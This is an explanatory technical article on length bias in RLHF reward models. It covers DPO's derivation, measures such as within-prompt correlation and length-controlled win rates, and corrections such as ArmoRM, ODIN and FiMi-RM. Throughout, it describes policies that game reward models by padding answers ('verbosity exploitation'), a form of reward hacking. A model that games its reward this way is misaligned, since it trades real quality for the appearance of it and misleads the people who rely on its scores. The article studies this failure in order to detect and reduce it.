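# Length bias in training language models against a reward model, and what changes when scores are turned into preference pairs

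## How a model is trained against a reward score, and where the preference for length comes from

A language model starts out as a network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. Developers usually then adapt it in two stages. In the first, called supervised fine-tuning, they train it to imitate good answers. In the second, they adjust it so that its answers get higher scores from another network, the reward model. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score, intended to measure quality. When the scores derive from human judgements, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

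Models trained this way tend to write longer answers, partly because of length bias, which means that the score depends on a response's length in a way that quality does not explain. A model can then raise its score by writing more without writing better, which researchers call verbosity exploitation. Developers can correct the score for length, but many popular training methods use only the judgment of which of two responses is better, not the score itself. It is not obvious that the correction still works when scores are reduced to these comparisons.

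### From comparisons to a score

People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so the training data usually consists of preference pairs. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. The pair doesn't record how much better the chosen response is.

Getting from pairs to scores takes an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The model then sets

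P(A beats B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%.

To fit a reward model, developers typically take the fine-tuned language model, add a final layer that outputs one number, and minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the preference pairs. The loss is large when the rejected response has the higher score, and each training step raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, adding the same constant to the scores of every response to a prompt does not change it, so the data do not determine the absolute level of the scores.

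### Training against the score

The model in training is the policy, π. A frozen copy of the model from which training starts serves as the reference model, π_ref. Developers want high scores, but a policy that chases them without restraint soon produces text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores are unreliable. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drift:

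maximise, on average over prompts, E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here y is a response that the policy generates, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over such responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses and grows as those probabilities diverge. The weight beta (β) sets how strongly this divergence is penalized, so a smaller beta allows the policy to move further from the reference model.

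This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few lines. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into the task of minimising the policy's average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. The second term fits inside the logarithm, which becomes log(π / (π_ref · exp(r/β))). The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), makes it one, at the cost of a leftover −log Z(x) that no choice of policy can alter. What remains is the KL divergence between the policy and the normalised denominator, and that divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two coincide. The best policy is therefore

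π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by an exponential in the score, so small errors in the score can change the probabilities a lot. Suppose a reward model adds 0.002 points per token for no good reason. A hundred superfluous tokens then add 0.2 points. At a beta of 0.1, the probability of the padded response relative to an equally good short one is e² times, or about seven times, what it was under the reference model.

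The sum Z(x), called the partition function, runs over every response the model could write. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are around 10^450 responses of a hundred tokens alone, which is too many to add up. Z(x) is also the average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over responses from the reference model, so it could in principle be estimated by sampling. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) show in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that this fails because rare responses with very high scores dominate the average, and a sample of ordinary size contains none of them. They calculate that a usable estimate takes about 10^40 samples if scores follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1.

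One family of methods never needs Z(x). Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the classical algorithm for RLHF, samples responses from the policy as it trains, scores them, and shifts probability towards the better ones. It works, but it requires fresh text throughout training, with the cost that this brings. The other family fits the policy directly to the formula for the optimum, and can do so on responses that somebody collected beforehand. These methods have to deal with the partition function, and comparison offers the easiest way. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives

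r(x, y) = β · log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

The last term depends on the prompt alone. Subtract the equation for response B from the equation for response A, both to the same prompt, and it vanishes:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β · log(π_opt(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)) − β · log(π_opt(B|x)/π_ref(B|x)).

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on this difference. Rafailov and colleagues therefore put the right-hand side into the loss for fitting a reward model, replacing the optimal policy with the policy being trained. The resulting method, DPO, trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The quantity β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) serves as the score in this loss and is called the implicit reward. It is higher the more likely the policy makes a response relative to the reference model.

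Subtracting one score from the other removes only what the two responses have in common. Their lengths differ, so any part of the score that depends on length remains in the comparison.

### Where length enters

Annotators choose longer responses more often than not, and so do AI judges, the language models that developers use in place of annotators. The length gap is slight in two sets of human comparisons described in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024). Chosen responses have a mean length of 79.6 and rejected responses 75.7 in a dialogue dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and the means are 37.9 and 35.2 in a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. For *From Lists to Emojis*, a study of formatting biases, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted words in four other datasets and found wider gaps.

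| Collection | Source of the labels | Mean words, chosen | Mean words, rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Arena (users compare chatbots) | Humans | 191.6 | 159.8 | 1.20 |
| AlpacaEval (258 models against a baseline) | GPT-4 | 325.4 | 239.4 | 1.36 |
| UltraFeedback (four models answer each prompt) | GPT-4, after marking four separate qualities | 198.3 | 175.5 | 1.13 |
| RLHFlow-Preference (a merger of open datasets) | Mixed | 167.3 | 140.0 | 1.19 |

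Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 generally has a stronger preference than humans for length and the other formatting features in their study. The table is only weak evidence of this for length, because the humans and GPT-4 judged different responses from different models. The low ratio for UltraFeedback suggests a milder bias. Zhang and colleagues say this may be because GPT-4 scored helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately, and the average score decided the winner, but they did not test this explanation.

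None of these gaps is necessarily a bias, because a longer response often contains more, such as a step the shorter one missed, a caveat or a second example. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from its experiments, in which the model is asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. Before RLHF, the model answered briefly and wrongly that the magnet would separate the paper cups and plastic cups. After RLHF, it correctly chose the iron and aluminium nails and added a paragraph about glass, cups, sand and salt, including a muddled account of the physics. The second answer is better, but the label "second beats first" fits a reward for correct answers and a reward for long ones equally well.

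More data help only partly. Pairs in which a short correct answer beats a long wrong one would help separate the effect of correctness from that of length, provided that the dataset has enough of them and the reward model learns from them. But if annotators like length for its own sake, their labels treat it as quality, and a reward model that fits those labels perfectly will reproduce the bias. No amount of ranking data from the same annotators can reveal the error. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed scores, describes the problem as one of compression. People judge an answer by many criteria, but a score is a single number, and the surface features it still reflects, such as verbosity, are easier for a policy to produce than better reasoning. By this account, AI judges have the same problem, because the score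 then imitates another model's approximation of human judgement, including whatever that model misses. The survey calls this idea a hypothesis, and it is better read as a way of organizing known failures than as a finding about any one of them.

### How much of the reward gain was length

Singhal and colleagues made the classic measurement of how much of the gain in reward score comes from longer responses. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three collections of preference pairs. In WebGPT, humans compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, upvotes on technical forums decided the winner. In RLCD, a language model wrote one response under a prompt for good answers and the other under a prompt for bad ones. Singhal and colleagues then sorted the responses from before and after PPO into bins 20 tokens wide and compared average scores within each bin. Any gain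 within the bins occurred at roughly equal length, and the rest came from the shift towards longer responses.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Pairs in which the longer response is the chosen one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of score and length among responses to one prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
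| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| The same share under a heavier KL penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |
| Win rate over the starting model, PPO on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, PPO on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2.0% figure for WebGPT needs careful interpretation because responses before and after training hardly overlapped in length, so few bins held both kinds. The experiment therefore also included a run with a heavier penalty, which kept the lengths closer together. On Stack, the starting responses were already near the length limit, so PPO had little room to gain by lengthening them. A more basic limitation is that the method attributes to length every gain that comes with extra length, including any that the extra content justified. It shows that scores and length rose together, but not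 that the extra text was worthless.

For the last row of the table, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. PPO maximised 1 − |length/L − 1|, which peaks when a response reaches a target length L (156, 250 and 120 tokens on the three collections, in the order of the table). A panel of AI judges, built to imitate human annotators, rated the results about as highly as those of ordinary PPO. The judges do not seem to have been rewarding length alone. When the experimenters drew eight responses from the starting model and kept the longest, the win rates were only 48%, 57% and 52%, although on WebGPT and RLCD these responses were longer than those of the policy trained on length alone. The experimenters guess that the KL penalty blocks easy ways of adding length, such as repetition, and so pushes the policy towards more descriptive text. Without the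 penalty the win rates fell to 53%, 58% and 51%, which fits the guess on two collections out of three.

Several results show that the preference for length comes from the reward model and its data, not from PPO alone. The same team trained a reward model on comparisons of harmlessness, and its scores had a correlation with length of about −0.3. PPO on this model did not lengthen responses, perhaps because a short refusal is often harmless. The helpfulness reward models gave the two responses in most training pairs nearly equal scores. When the scores differed widely, the longer response usually scored higher, even in pairs where the model confidently preferred the wrong response. As a result, although the labels favored the longer response in only 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, the reward model's scores were strongly correlated with length (0.72).

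Removing the imbalance from the data gave mixed results. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until the longer response was preferred as often as the shorter one at each difference in length. On WebGPT the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy on new pairs fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% that guessing gives. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62. Balancing worked on Stack, where the new policy wrote shorter responses than the starting model, and the judges preferred them to those of ordinary PPO 57% of the time. These results come from small models and public datasets from 2021 to 2023, so the percentages should not be applied to the reward models that developers build today.

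A small amount of biased data can make a reward model favour formatting. Zhang and colleagues took preference pairs from UltraFeedback, removed those that contained bold text or lists, and added a few pairs whose two responses were identical except that the chosen one had the formatting. They trained a reward model from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on each mixture and tested it on 200 pairs of the same kind, where an unbiased model should favour the formatted version half of the time. Without the added pairs, the model favoured lists 51% of the time. Adding 0.14%, at most about a hundred pairs, raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%. Policies trained on such scores used more bold text and more lists, and the effect was stronger when training kept sampling and scoring new responses, as PPO does, than when it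 used one fixed batch.

These experiments did not manipulate length, and the two responses in each added pair differed in only one way, with the label always favoring the same kind of response. Natural pairs differ in many ways, which should weaken what a model learns from them about length. But nearly all of them differ in length to some degree, so the model can learn the preference from the whole dataset, whereas the added pairs made up less than 1% of it. It therefore seems unlikely that a developer could eliminate length bias by removing a few bad examples.

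Annotators or an AI judge first label preference pairs, and the developer fits a reward model to them, with or without a correction for length. The developer then collects responses, scores them, and either keeps the numerical scores or binarises them, recording only which of two scores is higher. Next, the developer chooses a loss that suits the signal. DPO and its variant SimPO take preference pairs, REBEL takes differences between scores, and QRPO, the method of Matrenok and colleagues, takes single transformed scores. Finally, the developer trains the policy under some value of beta and checks whether its responses have become better or merely longer.

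## Measuring length bias in a reward model and in a trained policy

Researchers use the term length bias for three different quantities. The first is how strongly a reward model's score depends on the length of a response. The second is how much longer the trained policy's responses are, on average, than the reference model's. The third is how strongly the policy's implicit reward, which measures how much more likely the policy makes a response than the reference model does, rises with the response's length. These quantities can change independently. A policy may write longer answers under an unbiased reward model because the longer answers are better, and a policy whose answers have not grown may still have an implicit reward that rises with length.

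### Correlation across prompts and within a prompt

The simplest test of a reward model is to score a collection of responses and correlate the scores with the lengths. A pooled correlation treats the responses to all prompts as one set. A within-prompt correlation compares only responses to the same prompt, and researchers then average it over prompts. The two can disagree completely, as in this invented case:

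| Prompt | Length of response in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 2 |
| First | 200 | 4 |
| Second | 300 | 1 |
| Second | 400 | 3 |

For each prompt, the score rises by two points for every 100 additional tokens, so the within-prompt correlation is 1. The pooled correlation is exactly zero because the second prompt has longer responses and lower scores overall. Pooling can just as easily produce the opposite error. If a reward model ignores length but gives high scores to all responses on a topic that calls for long responses, the pooled correlation is positive.

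The within-prompt correlation is the relevant one for training, because the pooled correlation can change when the optimal policy doesn't. Adding a constant to the scores of every response to one prompt can raise or lower the pooled correlation. But it leaves the ranking of those responses the same, and it doesn't change the optimal policy, because the partition function Z(x) absorbs the constant.

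A correction for length bias can lower the pooled correlation between length and score without lowering the within-prompt correlation. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had five reward models score 64 responses to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests. The pooled correlation averaged 0.316 in absolute value, and the within-prompt correlation only 0.10. They then applied a correction published by Huang and colleagues, which estimates the effect of length across all prompts together. The pooled correlation fell to 0.037, but the within-prompt correlation rose slightly, to 0.116. After the correction, four of the five models had a negative within-prompt correlation, meaning a mild preference for shorter responses.

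Even a within-prompt correlation describes a reward model only on the responses it was measured on. Suppose a score is flat up to 300 tokens and rises after that. A test set of responses shorter than 300 tokens gives a correlation of zero, but a policy in training can still learn to write longer responses to raise its score. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), whose team overlaps with that of the previous paper, proves a general version of this point. It constructs four cases that differ only in the reference model. Every measurement on a fixed test set gives the same result in all four, even for a tester who knows the true quality of each response. Yet after training against the corrected score, the policy improves in two cases and gets worse in the other two, and in one case of each pair it also picks up another bias. The proof uses a simplified setting with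 normally distributed features, so it shows that such failures are possible, not how common they are.

A correlation between length and reward score doesn't separate the effect of length from that of quality, because longer responses are often more complete. To find out whether length itself affects the score, an experimenter has to change the length and hold everything else constant.

### Changing only the wordiness

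Fein and colleagues ran such a test on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems whose answers are easy to check. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times, then sampled one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution to be at least two to three times as long, with instructions to explain every step and keep the same answer. These verbose versions averaged 477 words.

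Each reward model then scored all three texts. The measure is how often a model scores the correct solution above the incorrect one, first with the correct solution in its concise form and then in its verbose form. A reward model without length bias should do equally well with both. The table shows these results beside the correlations for the same models. The pooled correlations are rank correlations from RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models.

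| Reward model | Correct solution wins, concise | Correct solution wins, verbose | Pooled correlation, RewardBench2 | Within-prompt correlation, AlpacaEval | Within-prompt correlation, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |
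| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, shows the classic bias towards long responses. Its accuracy on solutions of ordinary length is 49.5%, about what guessing would give, so its 83.7% on verbose solutions reflects their wordiness and not an ability to recognise correct mathematics. The four newer models are much better at the task, but all of them do worse when the correct solution is verbose. AllenAI-Llama-8B drops by 25 percentage points, nearly to the level of guessing. The developers of the newer models trained them on data curated to remove the preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can introduce the opposite bias.

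The correlations alone would not have shown this reversal. On RewardBench2, all four newer models have a clearly positive pooled correlation, which would normally suggest that they reward length. Among ordinary solutions to the same GSM8K problem, their scores hardly vary with length. The penalty may apply only when a solution is far longer than the problem requires. Alternatively, the reward models may be penalising something else about the rewritten solutions, such as repetition or filler, which a naturally long solution would not contain.

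The second possibility points to a limit of the test, since a rewrite that triples the length of a solution also changes its style and density of information, and can introduce mistakes. A reward model can also reasonably prefer a concise solution to a padded one. Fein and colleagues require only that verbosity alone not make a reward model prefer a wrong answer, and all five models fail that standard. The test relies on mathematical answers being right or wrong, so its results are less informative about requests for advice or an essay, where extra detail may be part of what makes an answer good.

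### Average length and length-controlled scores

The most direct way to measure length bias in a trained policy is to compare the average length of its responses with that of the reference model's responses or the training data. Park and colleagues used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the dialogue and summary datasets in which chosen responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones. The policy's responses were on average twice as long as either the chosen or the rejected responses, and they were longer when beta was smaller. This comparison shows that the policy became more verbose, but not whether the extra text was useful.

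A fall in average length also does not prove that a correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, an algorithm that, like PPO, samples new responses throughout training. They reduced each response's score by a penalty proportional to its number of tokens. As they raised the penalty from zero to eight points per hundred tokens, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so someone who checked only that and length would have concluded that the penalty worked.

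A length-controlled win rate tries to combine length and quality in one figure. In AlpacaEval 2, the policy under test answers 805 prompts, and an AI judge compares each answer with one from a version of GPT-4. The plain win rate is the share of comparisons that the policy wins. Because the judge tends to favour longer answers, Dubois and colleagues added a regression in 2024 that estimates what the win rate would have been if the two models' answers had been equally long. Reduced to its core, the idea is to fit

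P(policy wins on prompt x) = σ(a + c · d(x)),

where d(x) is the difference in length between the two answers in some standard unit, a is the policy's advantage at equal length, and c is the effect of length on the judge. Setting d(x) to zero for every prompt gives the length-controlled win rate, σ(a). If a is 0, c is 0.4 and the policy's answers are one unit longer, the policy wins 60% of the comparisons, but its length-controlled win rate is 50%.

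The adjustment can also raise a score. A Llama model that Matrenok and colleagues started from won 10.8% of its comparisons before the adjustment and 18.1% after it, as expected for a model whose answers are shorter than GPT-4's.

The result depends on how well the regression separates length from everything else. It estimates c by comparing across prompts whether the policy wins more often where its answer is longer by a greater margin. If the policy writes more on the prompts it handles best, the regression attributes some of its real advantage to length. Fein and colleagues add that a correction estimated across all prompts need not hold for any particular prompt, a problem pooled correlations share. A length-controlled win rate is therefore useful for ranking policies that differ in verbosity, but it does not show how a policy treats length on a given request or correct the judge's other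 biases.

Matrenok and colleagues apply a similar adjustment to reward scores. ArmoRM, the reward model in their experiments, already had a correction for length, but they observed that it still favoured longer responses when these were unlike the ones used for that correction. For each prompt they sample responses from the reference model and compute the mean and standard deviation of the scores, μ_R and σ_R, and of the lengths, μ_L and σ_L. They express the score R and length L of each of the trained policy's responses in these units:

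R_norm = (R − μ_R)/σ_R and L_norm = (L − μ_L)/σ_L.

This step removes differences between prompts in difficulty and in the length that they call for. Next, they fit a straight line, R_norm = k · L_norm + b, to all of one policy's responses on the evaluation prompts. Finally, they subtract the part of each score that the line attributes to length and convert the result back to the original scale:

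R_LC = R − k · L_norm · σ_R.

Suppose the reference model's responses to a prompt average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 50, and their scores average 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The policy's response has 300 tokens and scores 0.19, so its length and score are both two standard deviations above average. If k is 0.3, the correction is 0.3 × 2 × 0.02 = 0.012, and the length-controlled reward is 0.19 − 0.012 = 0.178.

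The method estimates k separately for each policy, from the variation in length among that policy's own responses. If every response were two standard deviations longer than the reference average, L_norm would never vary, and we could not tell from the data how much of the higher scores came from length. If lengths varied only slightly, k could be estimated but might be far off. Because k differs between policies, identical responses from different policies can get different corrected scores for the same prompt. Like the length-controlled win rate, the method also removes any benefit that longer responses bring through better content. The result estimates how a policy would score at the reference model's usual length, assuming that score changes linearly with length.

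### The slope of the implicit reward

The third measure is the slope of the implicit reward, β · log(π/π_ref), against length. Park and colleagues plotted implicit reward against length for their DPO policies and found little or no relation on the responses in the preference data. The implicit reward rose clearly with length on the policies' own samples, where length accounted for 30% to 46% of its variance.

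They attribute the verbosity to the slope. A policy is the optimal solution for its own implicit reward, so if that reward increases with length, the policy has learned to favour longer responses. Since the slope appears on new samples but not on the training data, they conclude that the implicit reward extrapolates badly, much as an ordinary reward model does on unfamiliar text.

Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, however the policy was produced. Substituting that reward, β · log(π/π_ref), for the score in the formula for the optimal policy cancels the reference model and leaves π. The implicit reward therefore describes how the policy differs from the reference model, but doesn't identify what training rewarded.

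There is a further difficulty, which a short derivation that comes from neither paper makes clear. A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token given the text before it. The logarithm of the ratio is therefore a sum over tokens:

log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = Σ_t log(π(y_t|x, y_<t)/π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t)),

where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is the text before it. When the policy itself generates the response, it draws each token from its own distribution. The expected value of each term, given the text so far, is then the KL divergence between the two models' distributions for the next token. A KL divergence is never negative. On the policy's own samples, the expected sum therefore grows with every token at which the two models differ, whether or not the policy has any preference for length.

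If the divergence is 0.05 nats per token (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms), a 200-token response has an expected log-ratio of 10 nats and a 400-token response has one of 20. At a beta of 0.1, their implicit rewards are 1 and 2. That difference could come entirely from word choice, for instance if the policy has become more formal throughout.

The sum of the divergences equals the expected log-ratio when averaged over all of a policy's samples. Among responses of one length it is an approximation, because selecting responses by length also selects for where the policy stopped. Suppose, as a toy model, that the reference model stops after each token with probability 1/200 and the policy with probability 1/100, so their responses average 200 and 100 tokens. Suppose also that the policy's word choice diverges from the reference model's by 0.05 nats per token regardless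 of length. Each additional token then adds an average of 0.05 nats for word choice and log(0.99/0.995), or about −0.005 nats, for not stopping. The log-ratio still rises by about 0.045 nats per token, even though the policy has halved the average length of its responses. For a policy that doubles the average to 400 tokens, the rise is about 0.0525 nats per token, so the slopes are nearly the same for opposite changes in length.

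Real language models do not stop at random, so their preference for length may contribute more to the slope than it does here. The divergence may also be larger at the start of a response than later, which would make the line curve. But the example shows that a positive slope on a policy's own samples is weak evidence of a preference for length, and that the steepness of the slope may mostly reflect how far the policy has diverged from the reference model.

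The derivation would also explain why Park and colleagues found that implicit reward rose with length on the policy's samples but not on the training data. The terms need not be positive on average for text that someone else wrote, and their expected value is zero or negative for text that the reference model generated. The same contrast would therefore appear even without bad extrapolation. Another of their results fits this explanation. Policies trained with an explicit length penalty wrote much shorter answers than ordinary DPO policies, yet their implicit reward still rose with length on their own samples. Some of these policies had also drifted further from the reference model than unpenalised policies that wrote equally long answers, so length alone does not determine drift. The average lengths show directly that ordinary DPO policies are verbose, but this explanation weakens the inference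 that bad extrapolation causes the slope.

Matrenok and colleagues improve the measure by expressing each length relative to the reference model's responses to the same prompt, so prompts that call for long answers no longer dominate the horizontal axis. They report a clear slope for DPO and SimPO and a much smaller one for REBEL and QRPO. However, the log-ratio still grows with each token, so policies can have different slopes just because they have drifted by different amounts. Prompts also still differ on the vertical axis, because the implicit reward leaves out the term β · log Z(x), which varies from prompt to prompt.

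The measure has another problem for SimPO, whose loss replaces the usual implicit reward with a length-normalised one. Training therefore does not optimise the quantity on the vertical axis. The log-ratio still describes how a SimPO policy differs from the reference model, but a positive slope does not show that training failed to optimise SimPO's objective. The beta in SimPO's loss also has a different scale, so it cannot be used as the weight in the formula.

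A better measure would subtract the log-ratio's expected growth. Both models give their full distribution over the next token, so one can compute the KL divergence at each position of a sampled response and subtract the sum from the log-ratio. In the toy model, the remainder falls by about 0.007 nats per token for the policy that halves its response length and rises by about 0.002 for the policy that doubles it, so the sign of the slope matches the direction in which each policy changed its length.

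## Training a reward model to discount length, and how it is still exploited

Developers correct reward models for length either by changing how they train them or by adjusting the scores afterwards. Both approaches need an estimate of how the score varies with length, and that estimate comes from a particular set of responses. The policy then generates new responses, which can be longer than anything in that set or differ from it in other ways. Residual length bias is the dependence on length that remains in the corrected score. It can be negligible on the responses used for the estimate but large on those the policy generates.

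### ArmoRM and its verbosity term

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, the reward model that Matrenok and colleagues later used in their experiments. ArmoRM predicts 19 separate ratings of a response, including helpfulness, correctness, honesty and verbosity, and combines them into a single score. To predict the ratings, Wang and colleagues froze an existing reward model based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and fitted a linear layer on top of it, using eight collections of rated responses. A small second network, the gating network, weights each rating based on the prompt, so safety can count heavily for a dangerous request and hardly at all for a math problem. The weights are never negative and add up to one.

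Most of the ratings correlate strongly with verbosity, so a sum of them with non-negative weights would favour verbose responses too. Wang and colleagues therefore correct each rating r_i before weighting it:

r_i′ = r_i − λ_i · r_verbose.

Here r_verbose is the verbosity rating that ArmoRM itself predicts. The coefficient λ_i is chosen so that the corrected rating has zero Spearman correlation with r_verbose on the UltraFeedback collection. Spearman's correlation compares the rank order of two quantities and ignores the distances between values.

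Suppose λ is 0.3 for helpfulness. A long response with a helpfulness of 0.80 and a verbosity of 0.90 gets a corrected rating of 0.80 − 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.53. A shorter response with a helpfulness of 0.74 and a verbosity of 0.50 gets 0.74 − 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.59, so it now ranks above the long one.

ArmoRM penalises predicted verbosity rather than token count. It is trained to predict the verbosity ratings that human annotators gave in HelpSteer, one of the eight collections. This is arguably a better target than length, because an annotator may well find a 400-token answer to a complicated question less verbose than a 200-token answer to a yes-or-no question. But if a response gets longer without a matching rise in predicted verbosity, the penalty does not fully account for the added length.

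The final score can also correlate with length even when none of the individual ratings do. If the weights were fixed and the correlations were Pearson correlations, zero correlation for every rating would guarantee zero for the final score, because the covariance of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the covariances. But Spearman correlations don't add up this way, and the gating network changes the weights from prompt to prompt.

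ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two responses. A model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. The reward model that supplied ArmoRM's frozen network scored 83.6, but ArmoRM differs from it in the ratings, the gating network and the verbosity correction, so the gap between their scores doesn't show how much the correction contributed.

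### Teaching the reward model to separate quality from length

ArmoRM subtracts verbosity from ratings that it has already learned. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, try to keep length out of the quality score during training. Their reward model gives each response two numbers, a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L. The usual loss for preference pairs applies to the sum of the two. A second loss term is

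|ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L),

where L is the number of tokens and ρ is the Pearson correlation. It reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score has a perfect one. A third term pushes the two sets of weights that produce the scores towards being orthogonal. After training, Chen and colleagues throw the length score away and train the policy on r_Q alone.

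The length score lets the model fit the part of the annotators' choices that length explains. Without it, a quality score trained to ignore length would still have to fit those choices, perhaps through features that correlate with length.

Chen and colleagues trained the reward model on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The correlation between ODIN's quality score and length was −0.03, and the score's accuracy on new pairs was 69.2%, against 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. They then trained many policies under different settings and compared the best results at each average response length. In GPT-4 evaluations, policies trained on the quality score did better than the others at every average length from 210 tokens up. The advantage held for both PPO and ReMax, a simpler algorithm, even though the competing runs could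 also use length penalties and had more compute. Eight college students also preferred the policies trained on the quality score when comparing responses from policies of similar average length.

A Pearson correlation measures only how well a straight line describes a relationship. If a score rises with length up to 200 tokens and falls after that, the correlation can be zero even though the score depends on length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called FiMi-RM. The method first trains an ordinary reward model, which picks up the length bias. It then trains a small network to predict the reward model's score from the response's length alone, and this network can fit a curve of any shape. Training of the reward model then resumes with an extra penalty on the correlation between its score and the small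 network's prediction. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps so that the curve keeps up with the changing scores.

This catches curved relationships because a small network that fits perfectly predicts the average score at each length, m(L). The covariance between the score and m(L) equals the variance of m(L), which is zero only if the average score is the same at every length.

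Zhao and colleagues found a curve that was nearly straight up to 100 tokens and flatter between 100 and 200. Above 200 tokens, they could not distinguish the relation from noise. A straight-line correction fitted to all these responses would subtract too little from the short ones and too much from the long ones. Their own correction also has little signal to fit above 200 tokens, and modern policies often write answers much longer than that.

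The best evidence on both methods comes from splitting the test pairs by whether annotators chose the longer or the shorter response. Zhao and colleagues ran this test on Anthropic's dialogue data with 7-billion-parameter models, including their own version of ODIN. The last column is calculated from the accuracies and how often annotators chose the longer response, which was 66% of the time in the OpenAssistant data and 59% in the Anthropic data.

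| Test data | Reward model | Accuracy, longer response chosen | Accuracy, shorter response chosen | Pairs in which the longer response scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% | 78% |
| OpenAssistant | ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% | 73% |
| Anthropic | Ordinary | 80.1% | 58.7% | 64% |
| Anthropic | ODIN | 78.7% | 60.0% | 63% |
| Anthropic | FiMi-RM | 71.2% | 67.4% | 55% |

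A reward model that always matched the annotators' choices would score the longer response higher in 66% and 59% of pairs. ODIN exceeds both figures, even on OpenAssistant, where its scores have almost no correlation with length. This is probably because its loss computes the correlation over a whole training batch, which mixes responses to different prompts. That correlation can be zero even if the model tends to score the longer of two responses to the same prompt higher.

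FiMi-RM falls slightly below the annotators' 59%, and its overall accuracy is lower than the ordinary model's (69.0% against 70.8%). If the labels favor longer answers, some loss of accuracy is expected, because a model that ignores length will match them less often. The method could also have removed some genuine signal of quality. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often have good reason to prefer a more detailed answer.

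Each reward model was also used to choose the best of eight responses and to relabel preference pairs for DPO. With the larger model, FiMi-RM raised the length-controlled win rate for best-of-eight selection from 70.3% to 72.8%, while average length fell from 170 to 146 tokens. For DPO, the win rate rose from 68.1% to 70.2% and average length fell from 180 to 140 tokens. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the DPO gain was only 0.2 points. A win rate of about 70% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the evidence that responses got shorter is stronger than the evidence that they got better.

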